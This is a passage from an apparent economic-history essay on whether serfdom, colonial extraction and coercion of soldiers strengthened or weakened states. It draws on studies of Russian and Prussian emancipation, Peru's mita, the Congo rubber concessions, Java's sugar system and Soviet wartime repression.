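*P*<sub>f</sub> − *P*<sub>s</sub> > *W*<sub>f</sub> − *W*<sub>s</sub>

where *P* is what a worker produces, *W* is what the worker costs, and *f* and *s* stand for free workers and serfs. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 60, while a serf produces 80 and lives on 30. Freeing the serf raises the country's output by 20, but the lord's share falls from 50 to 40. Better technology does not necessarily change his mind, because it may raise free workers' wages as fast as their output.

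Domar and Mark Machina returned to the question in *On the Profitability of Russian Serfdom* (1984). They compared what buyers in the 1850s paid for estates with serfs and for land without them, and found that buyers were still paying for the serfs. Some buyers may have expected compensation if the state freed the serfs, but the prices give no sign that serfdom was about to die out because owners were losing money on it. Serfdom could harm Russia while still benefiting serf owners, so someone other than the owners had to end it.

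### Did defeat force reform?

Prussia is the usual example of a state that reformed because it lost a war. Napoleon beat its army at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806, and the peace treaty of July 1807 took about half its territory. In October 1807 the king and his new minister, Karl vom Stein, issued an edict that ended hereditary serfdom from 1810. The edict let peasants leave, marry and choose a trade without asking a lord. The reformers argued that people with no stake in the state would not make sacrifices to save it. But the crown had been freeing peasants on its own estates from labour dues since 1799, so defeat weakened the nobles who opposed reform and sped up a change that officials already wanted.

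Russia came under similar pressure in the Crimean War of 1853–56. Britain and France could supply their armies by sea, while Russia had no railway to the Crimea and moved much of its ammunition by cart. In 1856 General Dmitry Milyutin, later minister of war, argued that Russia could not build up a trained reserve as long as serfdom lasted. Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, and in 1874 Milyutin introduced universal conscription with much shorter service. In this case a military problem led fairly directly to an argument for emancipation, although the tsar also had other reasons.

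Other wars of the period fit the pattern less well.

| State | Result of the war | What happened to serfdom |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia | Lost to France, 1806–07 | Edict ending hereditary serfdom, 1807 |
| Russia | Lost to France, 1807 | No general emancipation |
| Austria | Lost to France, 1805 and 1809 | Forced labour dues continued until the revolution of 1848 |
| Russia | Defeated France, 1812–14 | Emancipation in Estonia and Livonia, 1816–19 |
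| Russia | Lost to Britain, France and their allies, 1856 | Emancipation, 1861 |

Defeat was neither enough to end serfdom nor always necessary. It seems to have led to reform when officials could trace the defeat to serfdom and the ruler was strong enough to overrule the landowners. The size of the loss does not explain which defeats led to reform, since Russia gave up little territory in 1856 but still abolished serfdom in 1861. Victory could delay reform. After 1814, Russian generals had little reason to think that an army of serfs was out of date until the Crimean War, forty years later.

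Fear of revolt is the main alternative explanation. In 1856 Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. Revolts also preceded emancipation in the Baltic provinces, where the landowners themselves led the reform. Fear of revolt is hard to separate from fear of rival states, because losing a war makes a government look weak to its subjects as well as to its enemies. Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen found in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015) that unrest among former serfs initially increased after the tsar's reform, as they learned how much they would have to pay and how little land they would get.

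Industry gave some landowners a reason to accept reform. In *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation*, Quamrul Ashraf, Francesco Cinnirella and colleagues argue that factory work needed care that owners could not get by force, so nobles who owned mills and workshops gained more from free workers than nobles who owned only fields. They found that Prussian counties where the elite had more such capital freed peasants from their remaining obligations faster. This is good evidence about the pace of reform after 1807, but much weaker evidence about the edict itself, which applied to the whole kingdom and came when Prussia had very little modern industry.

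The landowners also made sure they lost as little as possible from reform. Many Prussian peasants had to give their lords a third or a half of their land to end their labour dues. In Estonia the lords kept the land, evicted many peasants and went on demanding labour until the middle of the nineteenth century, and Raster reports that living standards generally fell in the decades after abolition. Still, the right to move helped former serfs who changed manors. On average, they moved to manors that demanded about two fewer days of work a week per unit of land, a unit that would have supported two to four households.

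The powers that had owned or protected serfs survived all of these emancipations. Prussia's kings became emperors of a united Germany in 1871 and ruled until 1918, and Baltic German nobles kept most of their estates until 1919. Competition had pushed these rulers to change how they treated peasants, and the change helped them stay in power. The Romanovs lasted until 1917. Russia's former serfs were still paying for their land when the revolution of 1905 frightened the government into cancelling the debt.

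## Did colonial extraction strengthen the empires that practised it?

Whether colonial extraction (taking output from people without a matching return) made the coloniser stronger, which is what matters in competition between empires, is a separate question from whether it harmed the colonised. A tsar who kept his serfs poor also kept Russia poor, because the serfs lived there, but Spain could ruin a valley in Peru without harming farms in Castile. Harm to the colonised weakens an empire only if it reduces what the empire can take while it still rules, or provokes a revolt that costs more than the colony yields.

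### Silver, rubber and sugar

The best evidence on lasting harm comes from comparing places that were alike until a colonial government coerced people in some and not in others. The oldest case is the mita, a labour draft that Spain imposed on more than 200 Andean communities in 1573. Each community had to send a seventh of its men at a time to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica, and some men had to walk 1,000 kilometres. The Crown imposed the draft because it wanted to restore output to the level of the 1550s, and epidemics had killed so many people that free miners had become expensive. The draft lasted until 1812.

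Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studies a stretch of the mita boundary in southern Peru where altitude, ethnicity and tax rates before the draft were much the same on both sides. Households on the mita side now consume about 25% less, and stunted growth is about 6 percentage points more common among their children. Dell attributes the gap partly to the absence of haciendas, large estates with their own dependent workers. Spanish officials kept them out of the mita districts so that landlords would not compete with the mines for men. Elsewhere the landlords stayed for centuries and later lobbied successfully for roads. Many people outside the mita districts worked for a landlord, so the study does not compare coerced people with free ones. Their descendants still ended up richer than those of neighbours whom the state had drafted.

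King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in two river basins. Each man there had to deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one area took about ten of those days. Armed sentries flogged, imprisoned or killed people who fell short, and had to produce a severed human hand for every bullet they used.

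Leopold's officials drew the concession boundaries around rivers that Europeans had barely explored, so villages just inside and just outside should have been similar beforehand. Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, find that people just inside now have about 1.4 fewer years of schooling and 26% less wealth, although the companies stayed for only 14 years. Most of the other large river basins in the country show smaller gaps, which suggests that living in a basin doesn't fully explain the difference. Lowes and Montero think bad local government is part of the reason. The companies replaced chiefs who would not cooperate, and chiefs inside the old concessions are 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected.

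In Java, the places the Dutch used most intensively are now richer than their neighbours. From the early 1830s the Dutch made villages set aside up to a fifth of their land, and often more, for sugar cane, which 94 water-powered factories processed for export. Each factory needed the cane from all the villages within four to seven kilometres, so its position limited where the next one could go. A whole row of factories could equally well have stood a little further up or down the river. In *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy*, Dell and Olken (2018) compared the real sites with 1,000 simulated layouts of this kind. Households within a few kilometres of a real factory now consume about 10% more and are better educated than those over 10 kilometres away.

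Dell and Olken's explanation starts with cane, which is heavy and has to be processed soon after the harvest, so the Dutch had to put factories, roads and railways among the villages. Other food businesses grew up around the factories and survived after the sugar industry collapsed in the 1930s. By contrast, conscripts in the Andes left home to dig silver in one distant place, and rubber only had to be cut up and dried. Olson's reasoning about public works also fits, because the Dutch took so much of Java's sugar that a road to the port paid for itself. The Congo companies had a roving bandit's reasons to take everything at once, even though they had the long leases of a settled bandit (30 and 50 years). The wild vines they were stripping were nearly exhausted by 1905, and plantations in Asia were about to undercut them.

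Dell and Olken compare places within Java, so they cannot tell whether the island would have been richer without the Dutch. They also think forced cultivation probably did great harm to the people who lived under it.

### Do extractive institutions cause lasting poverty?

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that Europeans settled where they could expect to survive, and there they demanded courts and assemblies to protect their own property. Where malaria or yellow fever killed most newcomers, a few officials set up institutions to extract resources, and local elites took these over at independence. They therefore expected the death rates of early soldiers, sailors and bishops to predict how safe property is today without affecting incomes in other ways. Using data from 64 former colonies, they estimated that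 giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's would eventually raise its income up to sevenfold.

David Albouy (2012) challenged the death rates, pointing out that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned another country's figure, sometimes on mistaken evidence. The data also mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who die much faster, and with forced labourers. Once Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and secure property was too weak to support the estimate. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that he had discarded almost 60% of the sample, including all of Latin America, and had classified campaigns inconsistently. They also showed that limiting the influence of the highest death rates strengthened their result.

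The reply answers Albouy's most drastic corrections better than his basic complaint that nobody knows how many settlers would have died in many of these places. Even good data would not rule out the possibility that the diseases that killed settlers also made the inhabitants poorer. The studies of Peru and the Congo avoid both problems and support the view that extraction can cause poverty lasting for generations. The evidence from Java makes it hard to believe that extraction always does. But even if Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson are entirely right, a former colony's poverty in 1995 could not have weakened an empire that had left decades earlier.

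### Making the colonised pay

The French governments in Africa had very little money for wages, so they made people work for nothing. Under decrees of 1912 and 1915, healthy adult men in French West and Equatorial Africa owed several days of unpaid work each year, mostly on roads and telegraph lines. Van Waijenburg (2015), in *Financing the African Colonial State*, estimates what it would have cost to hire them:

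value of unpaid work = population × 0.20 × days owed × daily wage

The 0.20 is a cautious guess at the share of the population that had to work. If a colony of a million people demanded ten days from each worker when the daily wage was one franc, it got two million francs' worth of work. The table compares this value with the cash budgets of five colonies.

| | 1913 or 1915 | 1929 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
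| Oubangui-Chari (now the Central African Republic) | 142% | 16% | 41% |
| Chad | 97% | 29% | 51% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 50% | 11% | 21% |
| Dahomey (now Benin) | 21% | 18% | 47% |
| Madagascar | 12% | 11% | 14% |

These figures are probably too low. Some men deserted, but officials often demanded far more than the legal number of days. In the mid-1930s, when West Africans officially owed about eight days a year, one observer put the real burden at thirty to forty. The figures also leave out men conscripted for longer periods, such as the roughly 127,000 who built the Congo-Ocean railway, more than 14,000 of whom died.

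Little of this work enriched the French treasury directly, but it helped make the empire cheap. Huillery (2014), in *The Black Man's Burden*, calculates that French West Africa took only 0.29% of France's annual public spending. Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues (2024), in *Colonialism on the Cheap*, cover most of the empire and find that it cost France about 0.5% of GDP between 1870 and 1919 and 0.6% between the world wars, mostly for the military. Africans who built the roads that troops and tax collectors used were covering part of the cost of guarding them with their own labour. France also conscripted most of its African and Asian soldiers after 1912 and sent many of them to fight in Europe. Those soldiers may have been worth more to France than the colonies' trade, because it had far fewer people than Germany.

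### Did the British Empire pay?

*Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (Davis and Huttenback, 1987) tried to work out who gained from the British Empire between 1860 and 1912. Its accounts of 482 firms (summarised in Balachandran, 1990, *Imperialism*) show that businesses in the empire were mostly more profitable than those in Britain or foreign countries until the early 1880s, and less profitable for the next twenty years or so. Defence cost each British resident just over £1 a year. If Britain had had no empire and had spent at French and German levels, each resident would have saved £0.63, under 2% of an average income.

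The people who paid for empire were seldom the ones who profited from it. Davis and Huttenback compared shareholders' registers with tax payments and found that the middle classes bore most of the burden, while aristocrats and London businessmen were especially keen on empire shares. A colony could therefore lose money for Britain and still have powerful defenders, much as serfdom harmed Russia but made money for its lords.

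Avner Offer disputed both halves of this calculation in *The British Empire, 1870-1914* (1993). He criticised how Davis and Huttenback derived profits from company accounts, and showed that British defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. Both countries conscripted soldiers for token pay, so their budgets understated what their armies cost. India's taxpayers also supported a large army that Britain used in China and Africa. The main value of a colony's soldiers and harbours may come in one war every forty years, so an annual profit-and-loss account is a poor measure of strength.

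O'Brien (1982), in *European Economic Development*, concluded that poorer regions mattered little to European growth, disputing a school of historians who gave much of the credit to trade with them. He calculated that in the late eighteenth century western Europe sold less than 1% of its output to Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the slave plantations of North America. Britain traded more than the average, though, and the estimates of slave wealth's effect on British industry suggest a modest gain.

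O'Brien's argument is about economies, but states pay for wars out of government revenue. At its peak, forced cultivation in Java brought in only about 4% of Dutch GDP but more than a third of the Dutch government's revenue, according to figures Dell and Olken cite. The share of revenue was so much larger because the government raised only around 12% of GDP in total. Extraction can therefore make a government much stronger while adding little to national income. It did not make the Netherlands a great power again, because the extra revenue could not make up for its small population compared with those of France and Prussia.

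### American silver and Spain

Spain received more colonial treasure than any other power and then declined. By the 1590s American silver supplied about a quarter of the Crown's revenue. It helped Philip II pay for his armies in the Low Countries and his fleets against England and the Ottomans, but he still defaulted on his debts four times.

Mauricio Drelichman argued in *The Curse of Moctezuma* (2005) that silver also damaged Spanish industry, through what economists call Dutch disease. When Spaniards spent the silver, they could buy more foreign cloth without raising its price much, but they could not import haircuts or houses, so these became more expensive. Builders and servants could then ask for higher wages, and clothmakers had to match those wages while still competing with foreign cloth. As this account predicts, Drelichman's price indices show that goods that could not be traded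 internationally became more expensive relative to goods that could.

*The Fruits of El Dorado* (2021), by Leticia Arroyo Abad and Nuno Palma, extends the argument to politics and to Spain's rivals. A king with his own silver had less need to bargain with the towns' representatives over taxes. England and the Netherlands had no such mines, so they got silver by selling goods, and the extra coin made their own trade easier. In other work, Palma and two co-authors combined data from several European countries to estimate how Spain would have developed without the treasure. They estimated that silver made Spaniards richer for about a century but left them about 40% poorer by 1750 than they would have been without it. This comparison is a rough guide over two and a half centuries, because plague and war hit the countries unequally, but the timing agrees with Drelichman's account.

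This evidence doesn't show that Spain declined because it mistreated miners. Spanish clothmakers would have had the same trouble if free workers had mined the same silver at the same profit. If Abad and Palma are right, part of the gain from the Andean labour draft went to Spain's enemies. The silver still paid for about a century of Spanish military dominance in Europe.

### Rights at home, coercion abroad

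Britain and the Netherlands gained more from overseas expansion than Spain and Portugal did. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to explain the difference in *The Rise of Europe* (2005). They found that after 1500, growth in western Europe was concentrated in countries that traded across the Atlantic, especially those whose rulers were already weak. They agree that profits from the trade were too small to explain this directly. They argue that where kings did not control the trade, it enriched merchants, who used their money to win limits on royal power. In Spain and Portugal, the Crown controlled much of the trade and grew stronger. The theory is plausible but unproven, because it rests on five Atlantic countries and on scores for limits on royal power that depend largely on historians' judgements of past kings.

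The limits on royal power protected only some people. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company killed, deported or starved out almost everyone on the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, and brought in slaves to work the groves. Its shareholders in Amsterdam, meanwhile, could sell their shares whenever they disliked how it was run. In Britain few men could vote before 1832, but the rich were well represented in Parliament, which controlled taxes and guaranteed the national debt. By the 1730s the government could borrow at about 3%, and it used the loans to fund a navy that protected slave ships and conquered colonies.

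Such a power offers rights and good pay to people whose willing cooperation it needs, such as lenders and engineers, and coerces people whose work an overseer can easily check. Distance helps to keep the two groups apart. A villager in Java could not move to Leiden the way slaves in Virginia could walk to the Union army. The same division existed inside many colonies. *Fiscal Capacity and Dualism in Colonial States* describes French colonial governments that gave settlers schools and electricity of the same standard as in France, while public money for everyone else was scarce. Canada and Australia governed themselves and sent hundreds of thousands of volunteers to fight for Britain during the First World War, but settlers had built both countries on land taken from people who had no such right to self-government.

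Coercing people overseas was not enough to make a country strong, and by the late nineteenth century it was not necessary either. Portugal did it for over four centuries and stayed poor. Germany had almost no colonies before 1884, yet it passed Britain in steel production in the 1890s. Switzerland grew rich with no empire. Treating investors and skilled workers well seems to have mattered more than coercion overseas.

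Even so, this doesn't show that competition punishes cruelty. The two-tier powers suffered no visible penalty for what they did abroad, and by 1920 Britain ruled over a fifth of the world's people. Coercion abroad may even have helped to fund better government at home. If Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson are right, merchants in London and Amsterdam won rights partly with money from slaves and conquered islands.

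### The end of the empires after 1945

Britain left India in 1947, and by 1975 almost all the overseas empires had gone. The clearest evidence of what had changed comes from France, where, according to Cogneau and colleagues, the empire's cost rose to 3.2% of GDP between 1946 and 1962, more than five times its share between the world wars. They find that most of the increase paid for the wars in Indochina and Algeria. The empire had cost France little only while the people in it could not fight back effectively. Cogneau and colleagues also find that development aid was small, contrary to the historian Jacques Marseille's 1984 argument that the colonies became a burden because France put so much money into them.

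Colonial governments also tried to win consent. France abolished forced labour in its African colonies in 1946, and public spending per head there quadrupled between the end of the Second World War and independence, according to *Colonial public finances in British and French West Africa* (Cogneau, Dupraz and Mesplé-Somps, 2018). Better treatment made the colonies less profitable to hold, but it did not make most people in them want to remain under colonial rule.

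Colonised people had become harder to coerce, partly because nationalist parties and trade unions could organise whole countries, and many of their members had served in the war. Japan had also shown in 1942 that European armies could lose in Asia, though it treated the people it conquered at least as brutally. Rival powers then helped rebels with money, weapons or diplomatic pressure. Some of these powers were freer than others. The United States pushed the Dutch out of Indonesia by threatening to withhold aid, while China and the Soviet Union, neither of which treated its own people well, armed the Vietnamese against France. As in the American Civil War, coercion became a weakness once an outside power was able and willing to support the people under it, however that power treated its own people.

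The most coercive empire did not fall first. Portugal was a dictatorship that still used forced labour systematically in Africa in the early 1960s, and it held on until 1975. Its own army officers, tired of fighting three colonial wars, had overthrown the government the year before. The Dutch had feared that losing the Indies would ruin them, but their economy grew at nearly 5% a year in the 1950s. Post-war rebuilding explains some of that growth, but the Netherlands evidently no longer needed Java. It had badly needed Java's revenue in the 1830s, when Belgium's secession left it close to bankruptcy. Britain ruled Bengal for 190 years, and Spain kept the mita going for nearly 240, so even if coercion eventually fails, it can last far longer than a few generations.

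## Do armies of badly treated people fight worse?

War is the most direct test of how much a power depends on willing people. A power can lose a war within weeks if its soldiers fight badly, whereas an empire lost some rubber or sugar when its colonial subjects worked badly. Soldiers must risk death in smoke, woods and darkness, where officers often cannot see who is firing and who is hiding. Soldiers can also desert, or surrender to an enemy who may treat them better. If Fenoaltea is right about care-intensive work, fear should be a poor way to run an army, though a reluctant soldier will still advance if he fears his officers more than the enemy.

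### Armies with persecuted soldiers

The political scientist Jason Lyall argues in *Divided Armies* (2020) that states fight worse if they have mistreated some of the ethnic groups in their armies. His measure of an army's inequality is

inequality = Σ *p*ᵢ*t*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of soldiers who come from group *i*. The value of *t*ᵢ is 0 if the state treated that group as full members of the community before the war, 0.5 if it discriminated against them and 1 if it used violence against them. If half the soldiers come from fully included groups, 30% from groups that face discrimination and 20% from groups the state has attacked, the army scores 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35. Lyall counts scores up to 0.20 as low and those above 0.60 as extreme.

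The data cover 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, and according to NDU Press it took 134 people working in 21 languages to compile them. The magazine Strange Matters explains how Lyall scores performance. An army starts with 1 point and loses a quarter of a point for each of four failings:

- It suffers more deaths than it inflicts.
- More than 10% of its soldiers desert.
- More than 10% go over to the enemy.
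- It posts units behind its own troops to stop them retreating.

Revkin (2022), in *The Costs of Social Inequality for Military Effectiveness*, reports that extremely unequal armies had a 75% predicted probability of mass desertion and of losing more soldiers than they killed. Lyall argues that this happens because persecuted soldiers have less reason to fight, trust their comrades less and can more easily organise an escape with others from their group. Commanders who expect this avoid tactics that require trust.

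The Mahdist state in Sudan shows the effect within one country. The Mahdi, the religious leader who founded it, united many tribes against Egyptian rule, and his army scored about 0.01. After he died in 1885, his successor relied on his own tribe and attacked its rivals. By the time Britain invaded in 1896, the army's score had risen to almost 0.68, and soldiers from the persecuted tribes deserted in large numbers.

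Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2021) debated the book with Lyall in *Roundtable XII-11*. One participant, Kristen Harkness, pointed out that the Mahdi's army had mostly fought Egyptians, and that British troops had beaten it easily whenever they met it. British weapons and training may therefore explain much of the later army's losses. They explain its desertions less well, because the Mahdi's soldiers had not deserted en masse even when they faced the British. Alexander Downes suggested that leaders may persecute rival groups because they feel threatened by them. If so, some of these armies might have fought badly even without the persecution, because their states were already falling apart.

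About a quarter of the armies with low inequality still lost more soldiers than they killed. In 1940 France scored 0.04 on Lyall's measure of inequality and Germany 0.075, yet the French army collapsed in six weeks. The measure counts only groups that serve in the army, so Germany's low score leaves out its treatment of Jews, whom the Nazis had barred from military service in 1935. Lyall's results are therefore evidence that a power suffers for mistreating people it sends to fight, but not that it suffers for mistreating people it does not need as soldiers.

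### Soviet soldiers and Stalin's terror

Stalin's state convicted about 3.8 million people of "counter-revolutionary" crimes, most of them in the 1930s, and then asked their neighbours and relatives to defend it against Germany. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022) linked the records of about 11.6 million Soviet soldiers to the number of arrests within 10 kilometres of each soldier's birthplace. They compared soldiers from places at most about 35 kilometres apart, because the police had chosen victims fairly arbitrarily within areas that small.

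Soldiers from places with 32 arrests were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be killed or wounded than those from places with no arrests. The average across soldiers was 21%. Soldiers from the places with 32 arrests were also slightly less likely to go missing and 0.7 points less likely to win a medal for bravery, which 18% of soldiers did. A second comparison, between places on either side of regional borders, gave larger differences of 6.3 points for death or injury and 3.1 for medals. Neither comparison showed a clear effect on recorded captures. The pattern also appears among soldiers in the same unit, and unit commanders had no list of arrests by village, which is evidence against the explanation that commanders sent men from suspect places to die.

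Rozenas and his co-authors explain the pattern with a model in which repression makes a soldier less willing to fight and more afraid to refuse. Let *ω* be the effort he would choose freely, *ā* the effort his orders demand and *r* the repression he has seen. The strength of his resentment is *α* and that of his fear is *δ*. A soldier who would otherwise do less than ordered chooses

*a* = (*ω* − *αr* + *δrā*) / (1 + *δr*)

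while one who would do more than ordered has no punishment to fear and chooses *ω* − *αr*. Suppose orders demand an effort of 10, and *α* and *δ* are both 1. When *r* rises from 0 to 1, a reluctant soldier's effort rises from 2 to 5.5, but a keen soldier's falls from 14 to 13. Repression makes more soldiers do roughly what they are told and fewer do anything beyond it.

This is compatible with Lyall's findings because the two studies make different comparisons. Lyall compares whole armies, many of which could not catch deserters. The Soviet study compares soldiers within one army that punished them ruthlessly. If the terror made every Soviet soldier less willing to fight, a comparison between villages would miss that shared effect. About half of the Red Army's losses in the first year of the war were soldiers who went missing or were captured.

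Lyall and Zhukov (2025), in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, studied what happens when armies threaten their own men. They counted the secret police officers attached to each Soviet division whose job was to catch and punish deserters. They estimate that for every two soldiers whom extra officers deterred from fleeing, three more soldiers died. Divisions with more of these officers also won fewer medals.

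Two similar divisions near Leningrad in the autumn of 1941 show how this worked. The 168th had 57 secret police officers and the 90th had one. The 168th retreated in fairly good order and launched repeated costly counterattacks. Men slipped away from the 90th at night, and its commanders avoided attacking because an advance would have given more men a chance to escape. In October, prisoners made up 20.2% of the 90th's losses and men killed made up 18.9%, compared with 3.7% and 33.9% in the 168th.

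In other wars, too, armies that posted such units behind their troops had fewer soldiers go missing but suffered more deaths relative to the enemy's. Since 1939, states that used them have won 27.8% of their wars, compared with 37.3% for states that did not. Losing armies may be more likely to use them, so the gap does not show that threats cause defeat.

Punishment can also backfire when soldiers see it as an attack on their group. During the First World War, British courts martial condemned over 3,000 soldiers to death, and the army executed about 12% of them, choosing almost at random. Daniel Chen (2017) used this near-randomness to estimate how executions affected other soldiers. He found limited evidence that executing deserters deterred others from leaving, but executing an Irish soldier for any crime led to more absences, particularly among the Irish.

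The Soviet Union won its war against Germany after losing more than 11 million military personnel. Its victory shows that coercion can win wars, but few powers have enough people to survive such losses. German cruelty also helped Stalin. Around three million Soviet prisoners died in German hands, so a Soviet soldier who hated Stalin soon learned that surrendering would not keep him safe. Germany could have given millions of Soviet soldiers a better alternative to fighting by treating prisoners well.

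### Do democracies win their wars?

If good treatment makes soldiers fight better, democracies should win more often, since their leaders have to answer to the people they send to war. David Lake found in *Powerful Pacifists* (1992) that democracies had won about four fifths of their wars since 1816, while autocracies had won a little over two fifths. Lake argues that voters stop democratic leaders from taking too much, which leaves society richer and more willing to pay for its defence, and that democracies also help one another against aggressors.

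In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam calculated that democracies had won 93% of the wars they started and 63% of those in which they were attacked, compared with 60% and 34% for dictatorships. They found little evidence that democracies won by producing more or by rescuing each other. They think democracies win because elected leaders, who may lose office after a defeat, start wars only when they are confident of winning, and because soldiers from democracies show more initiative. They also argue that enemy soldiers surrender more readily to democracies because they expect decent treatment.

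Michael Desch replied in *Power and Military Effectiveness* (2008) that many of these victories came in unfair fights, in which the democracy was much stronger or had a powerful autocratic ally. The Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany, for example, but the Second World War still counts as a victory for several democracies. Downes reanalysed Reiter and Stam's data in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009). Reiter and Stam had left out draws and had grouped states that joined a war later with states that were attacked. When Downes included draws and separated the two groups, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also described how Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965 despite doubts about winning, partly because he feared that withdrawal would hurt his domestic programme.

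Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long studied battles instead of whole wars in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004). Democracies seemed to fight better, but the advantage disappeared once Biddle and Long controlled for education and skills, relations between governments and generals, and culture. This is weaker evidence against a democratic advantage than it seems, because democracy may help armies win partly by educating soldiers better, and controlling for education removes that benefit from the estimate.

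Even if democracies clearly fight better, that would be only weak evidence that good treatment helps, because democracies can mistreat many of their soldiers and some autocracies treat theirs fairly equally. The United States fought most of its wars with segregated forces. In the roundtable, Lyall reported a correlation of only −0.22 between how democratic a state was and how unequal its army was, so differences in democracy account for about 5% of the variation in inequality.

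### Mass armies, schools and votes

A ruler also depends more on ordinary people when he can use more of them as soldiers. Before railways, a large army had to eat whatever it found along its route. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in war, and the countries with more track mobilised more of their people. There was no comparable jump after the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army.

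States could now put a tenth of their population into uniform, which meant recruiting from nearly every class. Scheve and Stasavage found that countries that mobilised for the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. They argue that governments could hardly conscript the poor without also taxing the rich more heavily.

Armies also wanted soldiers who could read. *Education and Military Rivalry* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Xavier Jaravel and colleagues, studied European countries over about 150 years and a larger group of countries since 1945. It found that governments expanded primary schooling more when they faced a military threat. France made primary school free and compulsory in 1881–82, after many French people had blamed their defeat in 1870 on Prussia's better schools. The paper also found that democracies invested less in primary education on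 average but responded more strongly to threats. Competition therefore gave even autocrats a reason to invest in their people, though their schools taught obedience as well as reading.

Some soldiers also gained political rights. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to all men over 21, and men who had served in the war could vote from 19. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But more than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War, and in 1919 the colonial government extended its wartime power to imprison people without trial. Germany and the Soviet Union raised huge armies in the 1940s without granting political freedom. Military service gave people a claim to better treatment, but they needed political power to enforce it.

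Countries have also come to depend less on mass armies. Onorato and colleagues find that armies shrank after about 1970, and they link this to cruise missiles and other weapons that strike precisely from a distance. They are less sure of this link than of the effect of railways, because countries may have bought missiles for the same reasons that they reduced their armies. If they are right, great powers needed millions of ordinary soldiers for little more than a century.

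### Slave soldiers and abducted children

For centuries some of the best soldiers in the world began as slaves. The rulers of Egypt bought boys from the lands north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam and trained them for years as cavalry. These soldiers, called mamluks, usually gained their legal freedom when they finished training. They took over Egypt in 1250, defeated a Mongol army ten years later and ruled until the Ottomans conquered them in 1517.

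The Ottomans also had slave soldiers, the janissaries. Officials took Christian boys from Balkan villages and forced them into the army, where the most successful could become generals or even chief minister. With no relatives nearby, a boy could depend only on his master, who gave him good reasons to be loyal. Pay and promotion made these soldiers fight well. Skilled cavalry and musketeers do work that takes a lot of care, so it made sense to reward them.

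Once rulers had armed these men, they found it hard to refuse them anything. Mamluks killed and replaced sultans. Janissaries deposed several sultans and blocked military reforms until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. The peasants who paid for these soldiers gained nothing from the soldiers' power. Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney argue in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013) that Muslim rulers with slave soldiers did not need to bargain with landowners the way European kings did. If so, a ruler can use a small, privileged army of outsiders to avoid making concessions to everyone else.

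The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a Ugandan rebel group, offered its captives almost no privileges. It abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 young people, and a fourteen-year-old was about twice as likely to be taken as a nine-year-old or a twenty-three-year-old. In *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, Beber and Blattman (2013) model a rebel leader's choice of recruits. Because children are weaker and take longer to train, he prefers them only if they are easier to frighten, mislead or indoctrinate, or find it harder to escape. He also uses more violence when he loses little by it. The LRA had few supporters left to lose, and the government of Sudan, which supplied its arms, did not object to its methods.

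Beber and Blattman surveyed people who had returned from the LRA. Only 5% had ever received a material reward, while 54% had been severely beaten. The LRA forced 12% to harm a relative or close friend, which made them think they could never go home. When Uganda offered an amnesty, the LRA's leader, Joseph Kony, banned radios so that his fighters would not hear of it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, he only had to make his captives believe that their outside option was worse than it was.

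Of those the LRA held for more than two months, 63% said they had felt some loyalty to the group. But about 82% of all abductees eventually escaped, and those taken at an older age left sooner. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman, 2010) concludes that adults are seldom easy to coerce because they have better alternatives and are harder to deceive. The LRA survived for decades but never came close to winning. Its methods suited a small group that lived by raiding, but they could hardly have worked for an army that needed engineers or gunners.

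### Recruitment in the Russia–Ukraine war

When Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. The government then relied mostly on paying people to enlist. In July 2024, Reuters reported that Moscow's city government was offering a signing bonus of 1.9 million roubles, and that a new recruit could earn up to 5.2 million roubles (about $60,000) in his first year, roughly five times the average Russian salary. According to Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, more than 400,000 people signed contracts in each of 2024 and 2025.

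These men chose to join, but a decree of September 2022 extended soldiers' contracts until the end of the mobilisation, so they cannot leave. Lyall and Zhukov also cite reports of Russian troops facing execution if they retreated, and of commanders holding men in open pits as punishment. Russia therefore pays people well to join and uses force to keep them. Its bonuses are high partly because recruits have some idea of these risks.

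Convicts had less choice from the start. The mercenary company Wagner promised prisoners a pardon after six months at the front. It recruited nearly 50,000 of them, and more than 17,000 died in the fighting for Bakhmut, according to documents obtained by the BBC and the Russian news site Mediazona. The defence ministry later took over prison recruitment, and the BBC reported in January 2024 that new convict soldiers had to serve until the war ended. North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to help Russia. South Korean intelligence reported that some killed themselves to avoid capture, so even one of the world's most repressive states could get its soldiers to fight to the death.

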